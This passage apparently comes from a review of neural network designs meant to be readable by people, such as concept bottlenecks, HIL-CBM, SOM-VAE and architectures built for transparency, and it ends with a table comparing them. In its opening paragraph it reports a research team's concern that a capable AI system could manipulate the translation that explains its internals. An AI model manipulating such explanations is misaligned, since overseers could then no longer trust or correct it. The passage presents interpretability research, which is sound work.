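A team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a programme for new research projects, argued for going further and designing the whole architecture for human readers. Explaining an opaque network after training requires a translator, and the team worried that a capable system could manipulate the translation. They wanted the computation itself to be readable, for example as a graph, with separate modules for separate functions so that a person could trace an output back to its causes. They presented these features as aspirations, and conceded that some translation may be unavoidable and that human language may be too inflexible or imprecise for a system's reasoning.

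Their advice on method is more original. They recommend that researchers start with a small system they definitely understand and enlarge it a little. Before training the larger system, researchers should predict what it will learn and how quickly, given its data and objective. If the prediction fails, they should return to the theory before enlarging the system again. The steps should become smaller as the system approaches human abilities. The team expected much of the predictive power to come from understanding the training data.

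Readable parts can combine into something unreadable, as the animal attributes did on a single map. Because of leakage, a part may also contain more information than its name indicates. Even without leakage, a label predictor with 22 concepts and 200 bird species has 4,400 weights, each with a plain meaning, and its answer depends on comparing 200 sums. Using fewer weights helps. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, HIL-CBM misclassified a bell tower as a church because of the concept "a bell", and a person could find that weight and change it. They also say that nobody has a good way to measure how often such repairs work.

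The objection shows that modules and names alone don't make a system understandable. It is much weaker against the advice about prediction, because someone who can't say what a combination of named parts will do finds out when the prediction fails. The colour experiments are a small example. Their predicted errors were close to the measured ones, and a failure over cyan led to a better design. It is unclear whether the method can keep up with systems that people want to use. Ten yes-or-no parts have 1,024 possible combinations and every further part doubles the number, so the theory has to improve much faster than the system grows.

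### What each design requires and reveals

| Design | What people must know or supply beforehand | What becomes readable | What stays unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with hard values | Concepts that cover the task, with labels for the training examples | The concept values and weights behind each answer | How the network computes each concept |
| Concept bottleneck with soft values or unnamed units | The same kind of labels, though the list can be incomplete | The named concepts and the effect of correcting them | Whatever else the values and extra units carry |
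| HiCEM with concept splitting | Labels for broad concepts only | Sub-concepts that someone can recognise from examples | Features that match no known concept |
| Multi-level splitting | Labels for broad concepts only | A further level, such as "red apple" | Unmatched features, and cases lost through errors in the parent |
| HIL-CBM | Class labels, and concepts that a language model can list and CLIP can recognise | Separate reasons for a general and a specific answer | How the two levels relate, and whether each unit fits its phrase |
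| SOM-VAE | The size and layout of the map | A typical input for each unit, its neighbours and likely next states | The names of the states, and how the network compresses its inputs |
| Concept anchoring | Which concept matters, and a few labelled examples | Where that concept lies | Most of what forms around it |
| Architecture readable from the start | A theory of what the system will learn from its data | In principle, every module and connection | Combinations that nobody can predict |
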